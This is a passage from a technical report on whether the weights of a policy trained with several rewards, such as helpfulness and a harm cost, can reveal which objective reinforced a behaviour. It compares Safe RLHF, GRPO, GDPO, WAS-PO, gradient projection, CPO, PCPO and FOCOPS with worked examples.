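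The proof also fails when the reward and cost losses are clipped separately, because the update then depends on more than the combined advantage. On the first step for a batch, the probability ratios are all 1, and Histories 1 and 2 still produce the same weights. That step raises the probability of caution on the risky prompt from 0.50 to 0.68, a ratio of 1.36, which is outside Safe RLHF's range of 0.9 to 1.1. On a second step with the same batch, the reward loss has zero gradient, so History 1 stops at $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.25$. The cost loss as published still has a gradient in this direction, so History 2 continues to about $a = 0.72$ and $b = 0.47$. If the developer reverses the sign of the cost advantage before clipping, both runs stop at the same values.

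A difference of this kind still doesn't show which objective produced the weights. A helpfulness-only history could also reach History 2's weights, $a = 0.72$ and $b = 0.47$, in a single step, with a reward advantage of +1 on the ordinary prompt and about +1.87 on the risky one. An investigator could rule out that history only by knowing, for example, that helpfulness advantages in this system never exceeded 1.

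An investigator also normally has only one set of weights to examine. To find out which of two candidate histories produced them, the investigator would have to rerun both, using each history's scorers, prompts, random seeds and settings. The answer would then come from the training records, and the weights would serve as a check.

### Training on after removing the cost

A developer might try to find out which objective reinforced the caution by removing the cost model, continuing training on helpfulness alone and checking whether the caution lasts. The policies from Histories 1 and 2 can diverge under this procedure. Suppose a new batch contains the same two prompts, $\lambda$ is zero and the policy again acts cautiously on both. In History 1, the helpfulness scorer still gives caution an advantage of +1 on each prompt. In History 2, it gives +1 on the ordinary prompt and 0 on the risky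 one.

After one more step, the policy from History 1 acts cautiously on the risky prompt with probability 0.85, and the policy from History 2 does so with probability 0.76. The policies had the same weights when the second phase began, so the gap comes from the different helpfulness scorers and not from a hidden difference between the policies. If the developer swapped the two scorers, the results would swap too.

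The continued training shows how the evaluators differ. The developer could get the same information without further training by using each helpfulness scorer to rate a cautious and an incautious answer to the risky prompt. The ratings would show whether the remaining scorer will sustain the behavior, which is useful to know before removing a penalty. They wouldn't establish how the behavior arose, since helpfulness ratings can sustain a habit that a cost penalty created.

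### How much of the reward can one recover from a policy?

Researchers who study reward identifiability start with a policy and ask which reward functions could have produced it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) groups all the reward functions that lead to the same observable result, such as the same policy. No amount of that kind of data can distinguish between reward functions in the same group.

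The size of the groups depends on the policy. A perfectly optimal policy shows only which actions are best, so many reward functions fit it. A Boltzmann-rational policy takes better actions more often but not always the best one, and its probabilities also show how much better one action is than another. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a policy determines the reward function up to two kinds of change. One adds a bonus for entering a state and subtracts a matching amount for leaving it. The other shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same.

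For language models the result is simpler. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on preferences without a separate reward model, starts from the usual objective of high reward with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the best possible policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

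where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model and $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. An investigator with both models can therefore recover how much better one response scored than another to the same prompt. Under these ideal conditions, the policy retains nearly everything about the single reward it trained on.

But in a system with two scorers, $R$ is the combined reward, $(r - \lambda c)/(1+\lambda)$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised the odds of a clarifying question over an immediate answer 20-fold. The question's combined reward is then about 0.3 higher than the answer's. With $\lambda$ at 1, the question may have scored 0.6 higher on helpfulness, 0.6 lower on harm, or any mixture with the same total. Skalse and colleagues show that an ambiguity in one quantity passes to everything computed from it. They analyze single reward functions, but the argument also works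 for a pair of scorers. The policy depends on the pair only through the combined reward, so no analysis of the policy can separate the two scorers' contributions.

They also show that combining two data sources with different ambiguities leaves less ambiguity than either source alone. With two scorers, a second policy could serve as the second source. Suppose the developer trains one from the same reference model with the same scorers and $\beta$, but with $\lambda$ at 0.5. If the question's whole lead came from helpfulness, its combined reward is now 0.4 higher and its odds rise about 55-fold. If the whole lead came from less harm, the figures are 0.2 and about 7-fold. The two values of $\lambda$ give two equations, enough to solve for both scores up to an amount that depends only on the prompt.

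This calculation requires optimal policies, and real training usually stops before reaching one. The equal-weights proof still holds after any number of updates. The weights of a policy that isn't yet optimal also depend on the order of the data and the random draws, so recovering even the combined reward from them is harder than the formula implies.

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the policy will be used. Skalse's group treats ambiguity as harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. By that standard, a company that deploys the policy unchanged doesn't need to know whether it came from History 1 or History 2. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) similarly argues that people care about what a deployed model produces, not whose data went into it. But a developer who wants the policy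 to ask fewer clarifying questions does need to know the history. Lowering the reward for questions would remove the only thing reinforcing them in History 1, while in History 2 the cost model would keep reinforcing them on risky prompts.

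## Do other ways of combining rewards or gradients keep the sources apart?

The proof in the previous section covers systems where the scores reach the policy only through a weighted sum. Other methods normalize each reward before adding it, combine rewards with a nonlinear rule, or compute a separate gradient for each objective. Their updates depend on details lost in a plain weighted sum, so they might leave a clearer trace of which objective reinforced a behavior.

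### Normalizing each reward before adding

GRPO usually starts by adding up each response's rewards. If response $i$ has total reward $R_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the responses to that prompt.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that summing rewards before normalizing them can hide how many objectives a response met. Its example uses two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. Suppose the first response earns neither reward. If the second earns one, the totals are (0, 1), the standard deviation is 0.7071, and the advantages are −0.7071 and +0.7071. If the second earns both, the totals are (0, 2). The gap between the totals doubles, but so does the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. Training therefore pushes equally hard toward the second response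 whether it met one objective or both.

The proposed alternative, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), normalizes each reward separately within the group and then adds the results. Suppose a group has two responses and the first earns neither reward. If the second earns one reward, that reward contributes 0.7071 to its advantage and the other contributes zero, because the two responses tied on it. If the second earns both, each contributes 0.7071. A final step rescales all the advantages in the batch so that their size doesn't grow with the number of rewards.

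The table shows the second response's advantage, before batch rescaling, when the two rewards are for helpfulness and for avoiding harm.

| Reward earned by the second response | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.7071 | 0.7071 |
| Harm avoidance only | 0.7071 | 0.7071 |
| Both | 0.7071 | 1.4142 |

GDPO restores the difference in advantage between responses that earn one reward and responses that earn two. But a response that earns only one reward still gets the same advantage whichever reward it was, so the advantage can't be used to identify the source.

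GDPO can make finer distinctions with more responses per prompt. Suppose that, out of four responses, only the first is helpful and only the second and third avoid harm. GRPO gives these three an advantage of 0.5 each. GDPO gives the first 0.63 and the other two 0.37 each, because a reward that fewer responses earned counts for more. But every response keeps the same advantage if the two scorers swap their outputs, so the advantages depend on how rare each reward was in the group, not on which scorer gave it.

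The separate signals can also cancel. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three responses each have a total reward of 1, but the first two earned one reward and the third earned the other. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO yields non-zero advantages here, which is true of each reward on its own: the advantages are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) for the first reward and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15) for the second. With equal weights, though, these sum to zero for every response, so the policy learns nothing from either reward.

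When both rewards are weighted equally, GDPO even makes it easier to construct two reward histories that end in the same policy. If the cost scores are negated, so that higher is better for both scorers, the scorers can swap outputs on any set of prompts without changing the policy's final weights. GDPO normalizes each prompt's responses separately, so every advantage in the run stays the same. Unlike in Histories 1 and 2 in the previous section, the sizes of the scores needn't match. With two responses, the better one gets a normalized score of 0.7071 for either a large gain in helpfulness or a small drop in cost.

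Unequal weights break this symmetry. With a weight of 1 on helpfulness and 0.5 on harm avoidance, the better response gets an advantage of 0.71 if it earned the helpfulness reward and 0.35 if it earned the harm avoidance reward. Someone who knew the weights and had a log of the advantages could tell which scorer was responsible. The finished policy alone doesn't provide the advantages, because training multiplied each one by a gradient and averaged the result with the rest of the batch.

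The proof by Ye and colleagues that GRPO merges different sets of rewards also gives a formula for the separately normalized version. If the competing responses stay fixed, the advantage of a response with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$ is

$$A = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k f_k(r_k)$$

where each function $f_k$ depends only on the competing responses' scores for reward $k$. With two rewards, the combinations that give the same advantage now generally lie on a curve instead of a straight line. But such combinations still exist, because no continuous function can turn every pair of numbers into a different single number.

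### What separate normalization improves

GRPO also makes each reward's influence depend on the others. Its denominator is the standard deviation of the total, and the variance of the total is

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \sum_k \mathrm{Var}(r_k) + 2\sum_{j<k} \mathrm{Cov}(r_j, r_k)$$

*CorrGRPO* (2026) uses this relationship to show that a reward with a large numerical scale can dominate the normalization. In the two-response example, a helpfulness reward contributes 0.71 to the advantage when earned alone, but only 0.35 when the response also avoids harm.

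Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, trained models on two signals from the models' own outputs: how often sampled answers agreed and how confident the model was in its tokens. When they added the signals before normalizing, confidence contributed roughly ten times as much as agreement to each token's gradient. They switched to GDPO's normalization to prevent this.

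Liu and colleagues found that GDPO usually trained better policies than GRPO. They first trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for following the output format. Over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.81% accuracy and 80.66% correct formatting with GDPO, compared with 30.18% and 76.33% with GRPO. The 3-billion-parameter model also did better on both measures with GDPO than with GRPO, but by less.

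They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, a change that is enough to distinguish totals of (0, 1) from (0, 2). The smaller model then reached 29.26% accuracy and never produced the correct format, so distinguishing more reward combinations doesn't guarantee better training.

In mathematics, Liu and colleagues rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. On problems from the AIME competition, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 29.8% before training, 29.4% after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. The share of its responses that were too long fell from 91.5% to 6.5% with GDPO and to 10.8% with GRPO. In coding, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on two rewards had pass rates 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher with GDPO than with GRPO on four benchmarks. When the researchers added a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were about equal, but the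 model trained with GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong responses.

Other groups report a less consistent advantage for separate normalization. In image-captioning experiments by Ye and colleagues, switching from separate normalization to ordinary GRPO lowered a score for correctness and completeness from 52.0 to 38.0, below the untrained model's 43.3. But *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on science questions, and GDPO's overall score was 3.5 points higher on one model, about equal on a second and 0.7 points lower on a third. The benefit seems to depend on the model and on how the rewards behave.

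Even with separate normalization, Ye and colleagues needed further experiments to find out which reward had caused a habit. They retrained the captioning model several times, leaving out a different reward each time. Without the reward for writing quality, the average caption length rose from 203 to 375, so they could conclude that this reward had been holding length down. They reached this conclusion by comparing training runs, not by inspecting one policy's weights.

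### When rewards rise and fall together

Many rewards are correlated. In the tool-calling experiments of *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju, 2026), a response could earn the format reward only if it also had a positive accuracy score. The two rewards therefore often rose together, so adding them counted their shared variation twice.

To measure the effect, Olaleye and colleagues rewrite the normalized advantages as uncorrelated components, each as close as possible to one of the original rewards. Let $\Sigma$ be the correlation matrix of the rewards, $\hat A$ the vector of normalized advantages and $w$ the chosen weights. With the components $z = \Sigma^{-1/2}\hat A$, the usual sum becomes

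$$w^\top \hat A = (\Sigma^{1/2} w)^\top z$$

So the weights on the uncorrelated components are $\Sigma^{1/2}w$, not $w$. For two rewards with weights of 1 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.6, the component weights are about 1.11 and 0.79, so the second is 71% of the first instead of 50%.

This isn't necessarily an error. Olaleye and colleagues point out that correlation needs no correction if the chosen weights are meant to apply to the original rewards. But it does complicate provenance, because the same update could be divided among the original rewards or among the uncorrelated components, and the format reward's contribution would differ between the two. Records of a run need to include which division was used.

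The group's own method, WAS-PO, multiplies the normalized advantages by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ before adding them, so that the chosen weights apply to the uncorrelated components. This can have a surprising result. If two rewards have weights $a > b > 0$, the one with the smaller weight gets a negative effective weight whenever the correlation exceeds

$$\rho^* = \frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}$$

Olaleye and colleagues observed this reversal on grade-school math problems. They gave correct answers a weight of 1 and correctly formatted answers a weight of 0.3, which puts the threshold at 0.55. Early in training the correlation was about 0.98, and the effective weights were 2.94 for correctness and −2.01 for format. The average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 over the run while accuracy kept rising. The update had penalized correct formatting, but an investigator who knew only the chosen weights would think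 the format reward had encouraged it.

WAS-PO didn't produce more accurate policies overall. With three tool-calling rewards, its average training reward was 3.8% higher than GDPO's, and it was higher in all seven pairs of runs. On new prompts, its accuracy was 0.438 and GDPO's was 0.446, but the difference was not statistically significant. With four rewards, its accuracy was about 0.03 lower than GDPO's in the two pairs of runs evaluated.

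Olaleye and colleagues also show that all these methods are close to ordinary scalarization. If the normalization statistics are treated as constants, GDPO follows the gradient of a weighted sum of expected rewards, in which reward $k$ has weight $w_k/\sigma_k(x)$ on prompt $x$. The term $\sigma_k(x)$ is the standard deviation of that reward among the responses to the prompt. WAS-PO also follows a weighted sum, with weights that depend on the correlations. Both methods change how much each objective counts but still merge the objectives before the policy update.

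### Nonlinear rules

A developer might not want to trade off helpfulness against harm at a fixed rate. Doubling an assistant's helpfulness may be worth little if the assistant is dangerous. A utility function can capture this preference by combining the scores into one number. Its effect on provenance depends on whether it is applied to average results or to each episode.

If the utility $u$ is a smooth function of the expected returns $J_1, \dots, J_K$, the chain rule gives

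$$\nabla_\theta\, u(J_1,\dots,J_K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial u}{\partial J_k}\,\nabla_\theta J_k$$

This is again a weighted sum of the objectives' gradients, but the weights change as the policy improves. Suppose $u = J_R(1-J_C)$, where $J_R$ is expected reward and $J_C$ is expected cost, each between 0 and 1. If expected reward is 0.8 and expected cost is 0.5, the reward gradient has weight 0.5 and the cost gradient has weight −0.8. If expected cost falls to 0.1 with expected reward unchanged, the reward gradient's weight rises to 0.9. An investigator can still divide each update into a reward part and a cost part if the weights were recorded.

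If the utility applies to each episode and training maximizes its average, that division can fail. Let $R_k$ be the return from objective $k$ in one episode $\tau$. The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[u(R_1,\dots,R_K)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[u(R_1,\dots,R_K)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

where $\log \pi_\theta(\tau)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the policy's actions in the episode. The policy receives a single number per episode, and that number need not be a weighted sum of the objectives' advantages.

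Suppose an episode has a utility of 1 if it is both helpful and harmless, and 0 otherwise. One policy is helpful and harmless in half its episodes, and unhelpful and harmful in the rest. Another is helpful and harmful in half its episodes, and unhelpful and harmless in the rest. Average helpfulness and average harm are both 0.5 for each policy, but the first has an average utility of 0.5 and the second has an average utility of 0. Two critics that accurately predict average helpfulness and average harm separately would give the same values for both policies.

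Liu and colleagues used a rule of this kind in their math experiments. Lowering the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had changed the share of overlong answers very little, because the length reward was so much easier to earn. They then gave the length reward only to correct answers. With correctness $c$ and length compliance $l$ each 0 or 1, the total reward becomes

$$c + c\,l$$

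A wrong answer earns 0, a correct but long one earns 1, and a correct and short one earns 2. With GDPO, the change raised a 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

A training log might list the second term as the length reward, but only correct answers can earn it. An answer loses the extra point if it is either wrong or too long, so crediting the whole point to correctness or to brevity is a matter of convention. The provenance ledger from the beginning of this report assumed that each objective had its own share of the update. With rules like this one, the developer has to decide how to divide the interaction between the objectives before filling in the ledger.

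### Combining gradients instead of scores

Some methods keep the objectives separate for longer by computing a gradient for each and comparing the gradients' directions. Two gradients conflict when their dot product is negative, which means a small step along one makes the other objective worse.

For example, in a network with two weights, let the gradient for helpfulness be $g_H = (1, 0)$ and the gradient for reducing cost be $g_C = (-0.5, 0.5)$. These gradients conflict because their dot product, −0.5, is negative.

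The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) looks for weights that are non-negative, add up to 1 and make the combined vector as short as possible. With weight $w$ on helpfulness, the vector is

$$w\,g_H + (1-w)\,g_C = (1.5w - 0.5,\; 0.5 - 0.5w)$$

Its length is smallest at $w = 0.4$, so the step is (0.1, 0.3), with a weight of 0.4 on helpfulness and 0.6 on cost reduction. This step improves both objectives by the same amount to first order.

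Projecting conflicting gradients (PCGrad) removes the part of one gradient that opposes another. If only the cost gradient is changed, the formula gives

$$g_C' = g_C - \frac{g_C \cdot g_H}{\|g_H\|^2}\,g_H = (-0.5,\,0.5) + 0.5\,(1,\,0) = (0,\,0.5)$$

Adding the helpfulness gradient gives the step (1, 0.5), which is $1.5\,g_H + g_C$ in terms of the original gradients. The projection has increased the weight on helpfulness from 1 to 1.5.

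The next table compares several rules. The last two columns give the first-order improvement in each objective, per unit of learning rate.

| Rule | Step | Weight on $g_H$ | Weight on $g_C$ | Gain in helpfulness | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the original gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| MGDA | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Project only the cost gradient, then add | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.25 |
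| Project only the helpfulness gradient, then add | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Project both, then add | (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Projecting only the cost gradient makes cost worse, because the unchanged helpfulness gradient still opposes cost reduction. The choice of which gradient to project therefore depends on which objective should take priority.

Projection also creates two reasonable ways to divide a step's effect between the reward sources. Suppose the gradient of a behavior's log-probability is (1, 0), and the step is (1, 0.5). Measured with the projected gradients, helpfulness increased the log-probability by 1 and cost had no effect. Measured with the original gradients and their final weights, helpfulness increased it by 1.5 and cost reduced it by 0.5. Both methods give the same total, but the cost signal opposes the behavior only under the second.

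*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2025) adds gradient projection to PPO for simulated robots. Its method, GCR-PPO, uses a critic with a separate output for each reward and computes a separate clipped loss and gradient for each. Rewards for completing the task take priority over penalties for things like high motor torque. When a penalty gradient conflicts with a task gradient, GCR-PPO projects only the penalty gradient. When two task gradients or two penalty gradients conflict, it treats them symmetrically. It then sums the adjusted gradients and applies the total to one policy.

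The method outperformed ordinary PPO on 10 of 13 standard tasks, with an average improvement of 4.6% across all 13. Munn and colleagues measured improvement as the difference between the two methods' scores divided by the average of those scores. Two large gains account for most of the 4.6%, and the other 11 tasks improved by about 0.6% on average. The paper's abstract reports 9.5% because it includes two more tasks, which the researchers designed to have more objectives. One of these, a humanoid running task, improved by 79.7% and accounts for most of the rise from 4.6% to 9.5%.

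The benefit was larger where more pairs of objectives conflicted, with a rank correlation of 0.736 across the 13 tasks. Separate critic outputs without projection improved performance by an average of only 2.1% on those tasks and did 12% worse than PPO on the two additional ones. This suggests that much of the gain came from resolving conflicts, not just from estimating the rewards separately. The separate gradients also let the researchers count conflicts during training, but saving the final policy doesn't save those gradients.

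### Strict priorities and updates with one source

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, enforce a strict ranking of objectives. With gradients $g_1, \dots, g_M$ in order of priority, their method looks for the direction closest to the lowest-priority gradient that doesn't make any objective worse to first order:

$$\min_d \|d - g_M\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i \cdot d \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } i$$

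The solution is the lowest-priority gradient plus non-negative multiples of any gradients needed to satisfy the constraints. If reducing cost has the higher priority in the two-weight example, the result is (0.5, 0.5), or $g_H + g_C$. Strict priority produces the same step here as adding the gradients, so an investigator who saw only the step couldn't tell which rule the developer had used.

This step also leaves cost unchanged to first order, so the top-priority objective could stop improving. To prevent this, Qiu and colleagues randomly choose how many of the highest-priority objectives to include in each update. With two objectives, about half the updates use both gradients and the other half follow the cost gradient alone.

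Updates that follow only the cost gradient have a single source, and a developer who recorded the random choices could identify them. But they change the same weights as the updates that include helpfulness, and the final weights contain only the sum of all the steps. The objectives are therefore mixed in the finished policy, even if some updates used only one of them.

### A claim that covers these methods

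Training can lose the source of a reward without adding weighted advantages. Utilities applied to each episode may not use such a sum, and gradient projection combines the objectives at a later stage. However, some updates in *LPPG-RL* use only one objective instead of mixing them.

If several objectives can change the same weights and the developer keeps only the final weights, those weights usually do not determine how much each objective contributed. In some cases, outside knowledge about the scorers may still make it obvious which objective reinforced a behavior.

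Adapting the earlier proof shows why this also holds for MGDA and gradient projection. Before clipping has any effect, adding the objectives' gradients with weights $c_k$ still gives the same step as first adding their advantages $A_k$ with those weights. A single helpfulness scorer that produced the advantages $\sum_k c_k A_k$ would therefore have caused the same step, so the step can't rule out such a scorer. For the step (1, 0.5), the scorer's advantages would be 1.5 times the original helpfulness advantage plus the advantage for reducing cost.

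But over a whole run, the weights $c_k$ usually change with the angles between the gradients. The single scorer would have to change its ratings to match, which a fixed reward model might not be able to do. Exact duplicates may therefore be rarer under gradient projection than under GDPO with equal weights, where swapping the scorers' outputs on chosen prompts works for the entire run. That would weaken the claim for gradient projection, but even without exact duplicates, an investigator wouldn't necessarily have a practical way to recover the sources.

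A developer can change either condition. For example, GCR-PPO already computes a separate gradient for each reward, so a developer using it could record how each reward affected a chosen behavior without changing the policy that training produces.

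## Do projected updates separate cost from reward better than Lagrangian penalties?

Instead of trading helpfulness against harm, a developer can set a limit on harm and train the most helpful policy that stays within it. Researchers write this as a constrained problem:

$$\max_\theta\ J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) \le d$$

Here $J_R$ is the policy's expected total reward, $J_C$ is its expected total cost and $d$ is the limit on $J_C$. In one standard test, a simulated agent collects apples and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb it touches, with a limit of 0.1. The limit applies to the average over episodes, so a policy that touches a bomb in one episode out of ten is roughly at the limit.

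Lagrangian methods turn the cost limit into a penalty. Projection methods correct each step so that the predicted cost stays within the limit. This correction is a multiple of the cost gradient and changes the same weights as the reward step, so projection does not keep the two objectives apart, even though it treats cost as a boundary rather than a score.

### A penalty that lags behind the policy

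PPO-Lagrangian is the general form of the method behind Safe RLHF. With $A_R$ for the reward advantage and $A_C$ for the cost advantage, PPO takes several clipped steps on $A_R - \lambda A_C$, and the algorithm then adjusts the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

Safe RLHF uses a logarithmic rule for $\lambda$ instead.

The multiplier carries over from one update to the next, so it depends on past violations as well as the present cost. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1, its learning rate $\eta$ is 0.01, and the policy's average cost stays 1 below the limit. Each update lowers $\lambda$ by 0.01, so it takes 100 updates to reach zero. Until then, the penalty keeps changing the policy even though the policy is well within the limit.

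The lag can also leave $\lambda$ too small when the policy discovers a rewarding but costly behavior, and violations then continue until $\lambda$ rises enough. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes the result as unsafe behavior when the multiplier is small, excessive caution when it is large, and oscillation between the two.

### Solving for the multiplier at every step

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) removes the lag by calculating a new multiplier for each update. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, approximate the constrained problem near the current weights $\theta_k$. For a change in weights $x$, they solve

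$$\max_x\ g^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^\top x \le 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}x^\top H x \le \delta$$

The vector $g$ is the gradient of reward and $b$ is the gradient of cost, so moving the weights along $b$ raises the cost. The number $c$ is the current cost minus the limit, so it is negative when the cost is below the limit. The matrix $H$ measures how much a change in the weights changes the policy's action probabilities. The last condition uses the step size $\delta$ to keep the new policy close to the old one, within what researchers call a trust region.

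The solution is

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \frac{1}{\mu}\,H^{-1}(g - \nu b), \qquad \nu = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{b^\top H^{-1} g + \mu c}{b^\top H^{-1} b}\right)$$

The number $\mu$ scales the step to fit the trust region, and $\nu$ is the multiplier on cost. (The CPO paper uses $\lambda$ for $\mu$.) In the formula for $\nu$, the term $b^\top H^{-1} g$ measures how much the reward direction would raise cost, and $\mu c$ adjusts for how far the policy is from the limit. CPO then checks the step on the sampled data and shortens it if it breaks the constraint.

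Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO) splits the update in two. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, first take the best step for reward within the trust region and ignore cost. They then move to the nearest point that satisfies the approximate constraint. With CPO's letters for the gradients, the combined update is

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + s\,H^{-1} g - \kappa\,L^{-1} b$$

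$$s = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top H^{-1} g}}, \qquad \kappa = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{s\,b^\top H^{-1} g + c}{b^\top L^{-1} b}\right)$$

The factor $s$ scales the reward step to reach the edge of the trust region. The numerator of $\kappa$ is the amount by which that step would exceed the cost limit, so $\kappa$ is zero if the step stays within the limit. The matrix $L$ sets the distance that defines "nearest", which is the change in the policy's probabilities if $L = H$ and the ordinary distance between weights if $L$ is the identity matrix.

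### One step at different distances from the limit

Suppose a network has two weights, a reward gradient $g = (1, 0)$ and a cost gradient $b = (0.5, -0.5)$. Let $H$ and $L$ both be the identity matrix, and let $\delta = 0.5$, so that the trust region allows steps of length up to 1.

Suppose the policy is exactly at its cost limit, so $c = 0$. PCPO's reward step is (1, 0), which would raise cost by 0.5. The correction is $\kappa = 0.5/0.5 = 1$, so the final step is

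$$(1, 0) - 1 \times (0.5, -0.5) = (0.5, 0.5)$$

CPO also computes a multiplier of 1, but it rescales the result to the full length of 1, giving (0.71, 0.71). A Lagrangian penalty with $\lambda = 1$ gives $g - \lambda b = (0.5, 0.5)$ before rescaling. All three methods move in the same direction.

If the policy instead has slack of 1, so $c = -1$, the reward step still raises cost by only 0.5. This is within the limit, so both projection methods leave the step at (1, 0). A penalty with $\lambda$ still at 1 again gives (0.5, 0.5), which gains half as much reward to first order.

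The table adds three more positions. The cost weights are $\kappa$ for PCPO and $\nu$ for CPO.

| Current cost | PCPO step | PCPO cost weight | CPO step | CPO cost weight | Penalty with $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 below the limit | (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 0.25 below | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.5 | (0.91, 0.41) | 0.62 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| At the limit | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
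| 0.5 above | (0, 1) | 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 1 above | (−0.5, 1.5) | 3 | (−0.71, 0.71) | cost gradient only | (0.5, 0.5) |

When the policy's cost is 0.25 below the limit, the policy satisfies the constraint, but the full reward step would violate it, so both methods use part of the cost gradient. A weight of zero on the cost gradient therefore means that the full reward step would have satisfied the constraint, not just that the policy already did. The weight can also be zero when the cost is exactly at the limit, if the reward step lowers the cost.

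In the last row, no step inside the trust region can bring the cost back to the limit. CPO then drops the reward gradient and takes the longest step it can toward lower cost.

### What a log of the multiplier shows

Suppose the second weight in this example controls how often the assistant asks a clarifying question, so that the gradient of the question's log-probability is (0, 1). The reward gradient has no effect on asking. With slack of 1, a projected update doesn't change the question's log-probability, while the lagging penalty raises it by 0.5. Under the penalty, cost can keep reinforcing a cautious habit for many updates after the policy has become safe enough, whereas projection stops that reinforcement as soon as the reward step fits within the limit.

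A developer who logs $\kappa$ or $\nu$ can therefore identify updates that the cost gradient did not affect. The cost model's scores alone wouldn't show this, because the model may score thousands of actions as harmful while the constraint is slack, and none of those scores changes the policy. To work out how much cost reinforced a particular behavior, the developer also needs the cost gradient, or enough data to recompute it, because the multiplier gives only the size of the correction.

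The weights don't show whether cost contributed to a step. In the example, CPO takes the step (0.71, 0.71) when the policy is at the cost limit. It would have taken the same step, with no contribution from cost, if the reward gradient had been (0.5, 0.5) and the policy had been well below the limit.

In general, a single reward scorer whose advantages equaled $A_R - \nu A_C$ would produce the same full-length step as CPO under an ordinary trust-region update with no cost constraint, because the matrix $H$ depends on the policy and not on the scorers. CPO's final check is an exception, because it can shorten a step that breaks the cost limit, which a run without a cost model wouldn't do.

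PCPO is somewhat harder to imitate. Its corrected steps can be shorter than a reward-only step, so a reward-only run would need a different step size whenever PCPO corrected for cost. If $L$ is the identity matrix but $H$ isn't, the update multiplies only the reward gradient by $H^{-1}$. A single scorer could still produce this step, but its score for each action would have to include the dot product of that action's log-probability gradient with $b$. An ordinary reward model takes text as input and has no access to the policy's gradients. Exact duplicates of a whole PCPO run may therefore be rare, but their rarity doesn't give an investigator a way to recover $\kappa$ from the final weights.

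Updates without a cost contribution may also become rare late in training. When the cost limit restricts how much reward a policy can earn, the allowed policy with the most reward lies at the limit, and training settles where the reward and cost gradients balance. In experiments by Achiam and colleagues, CPO brought cost almost directly to the limit and held it there. Most later updates would then include both gradients, as they do with a penalty.

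### Projections in policy space

The first-order method FOCOPS also uses the word "projection", but for a different operation. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, start by finding the best update among all possible policies, including those the network can't represent:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\theta_k}(a \mid s)}{Z(s)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A_R(s,a) - \nu A_C(s,a)}{\tau}\right)$$

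The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the advantages change the probabilities, and $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. FOCOPS then trains the network to minimize its KL divergence from $\pi^*$.

The exponent combines reward and cost before this projection moves the target policy into the set of policies that the network can represent. With $\nu = 1$, an action with a reward advantage of 0.8 and a cost advantage of 0.2 gets the same target as one with advantages of 0.6 and 0.

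In theory, FOCOPS finds $\nu$ by solving a new optimization problem at every update. This is impractical for large state or action spaces, so Zhang and colleagues use a running multiplier that rises when cost is above the limit and falls when cost is below it, as in PPO-Lagrangian. With slack of 1, FOCOPS would therefore keep penalizing cost until $\nu$ fell to zero. A log of $\nu$ shows how heavily FOCOPS weighted cost at each step, but not whether the limit required a correction at that step.

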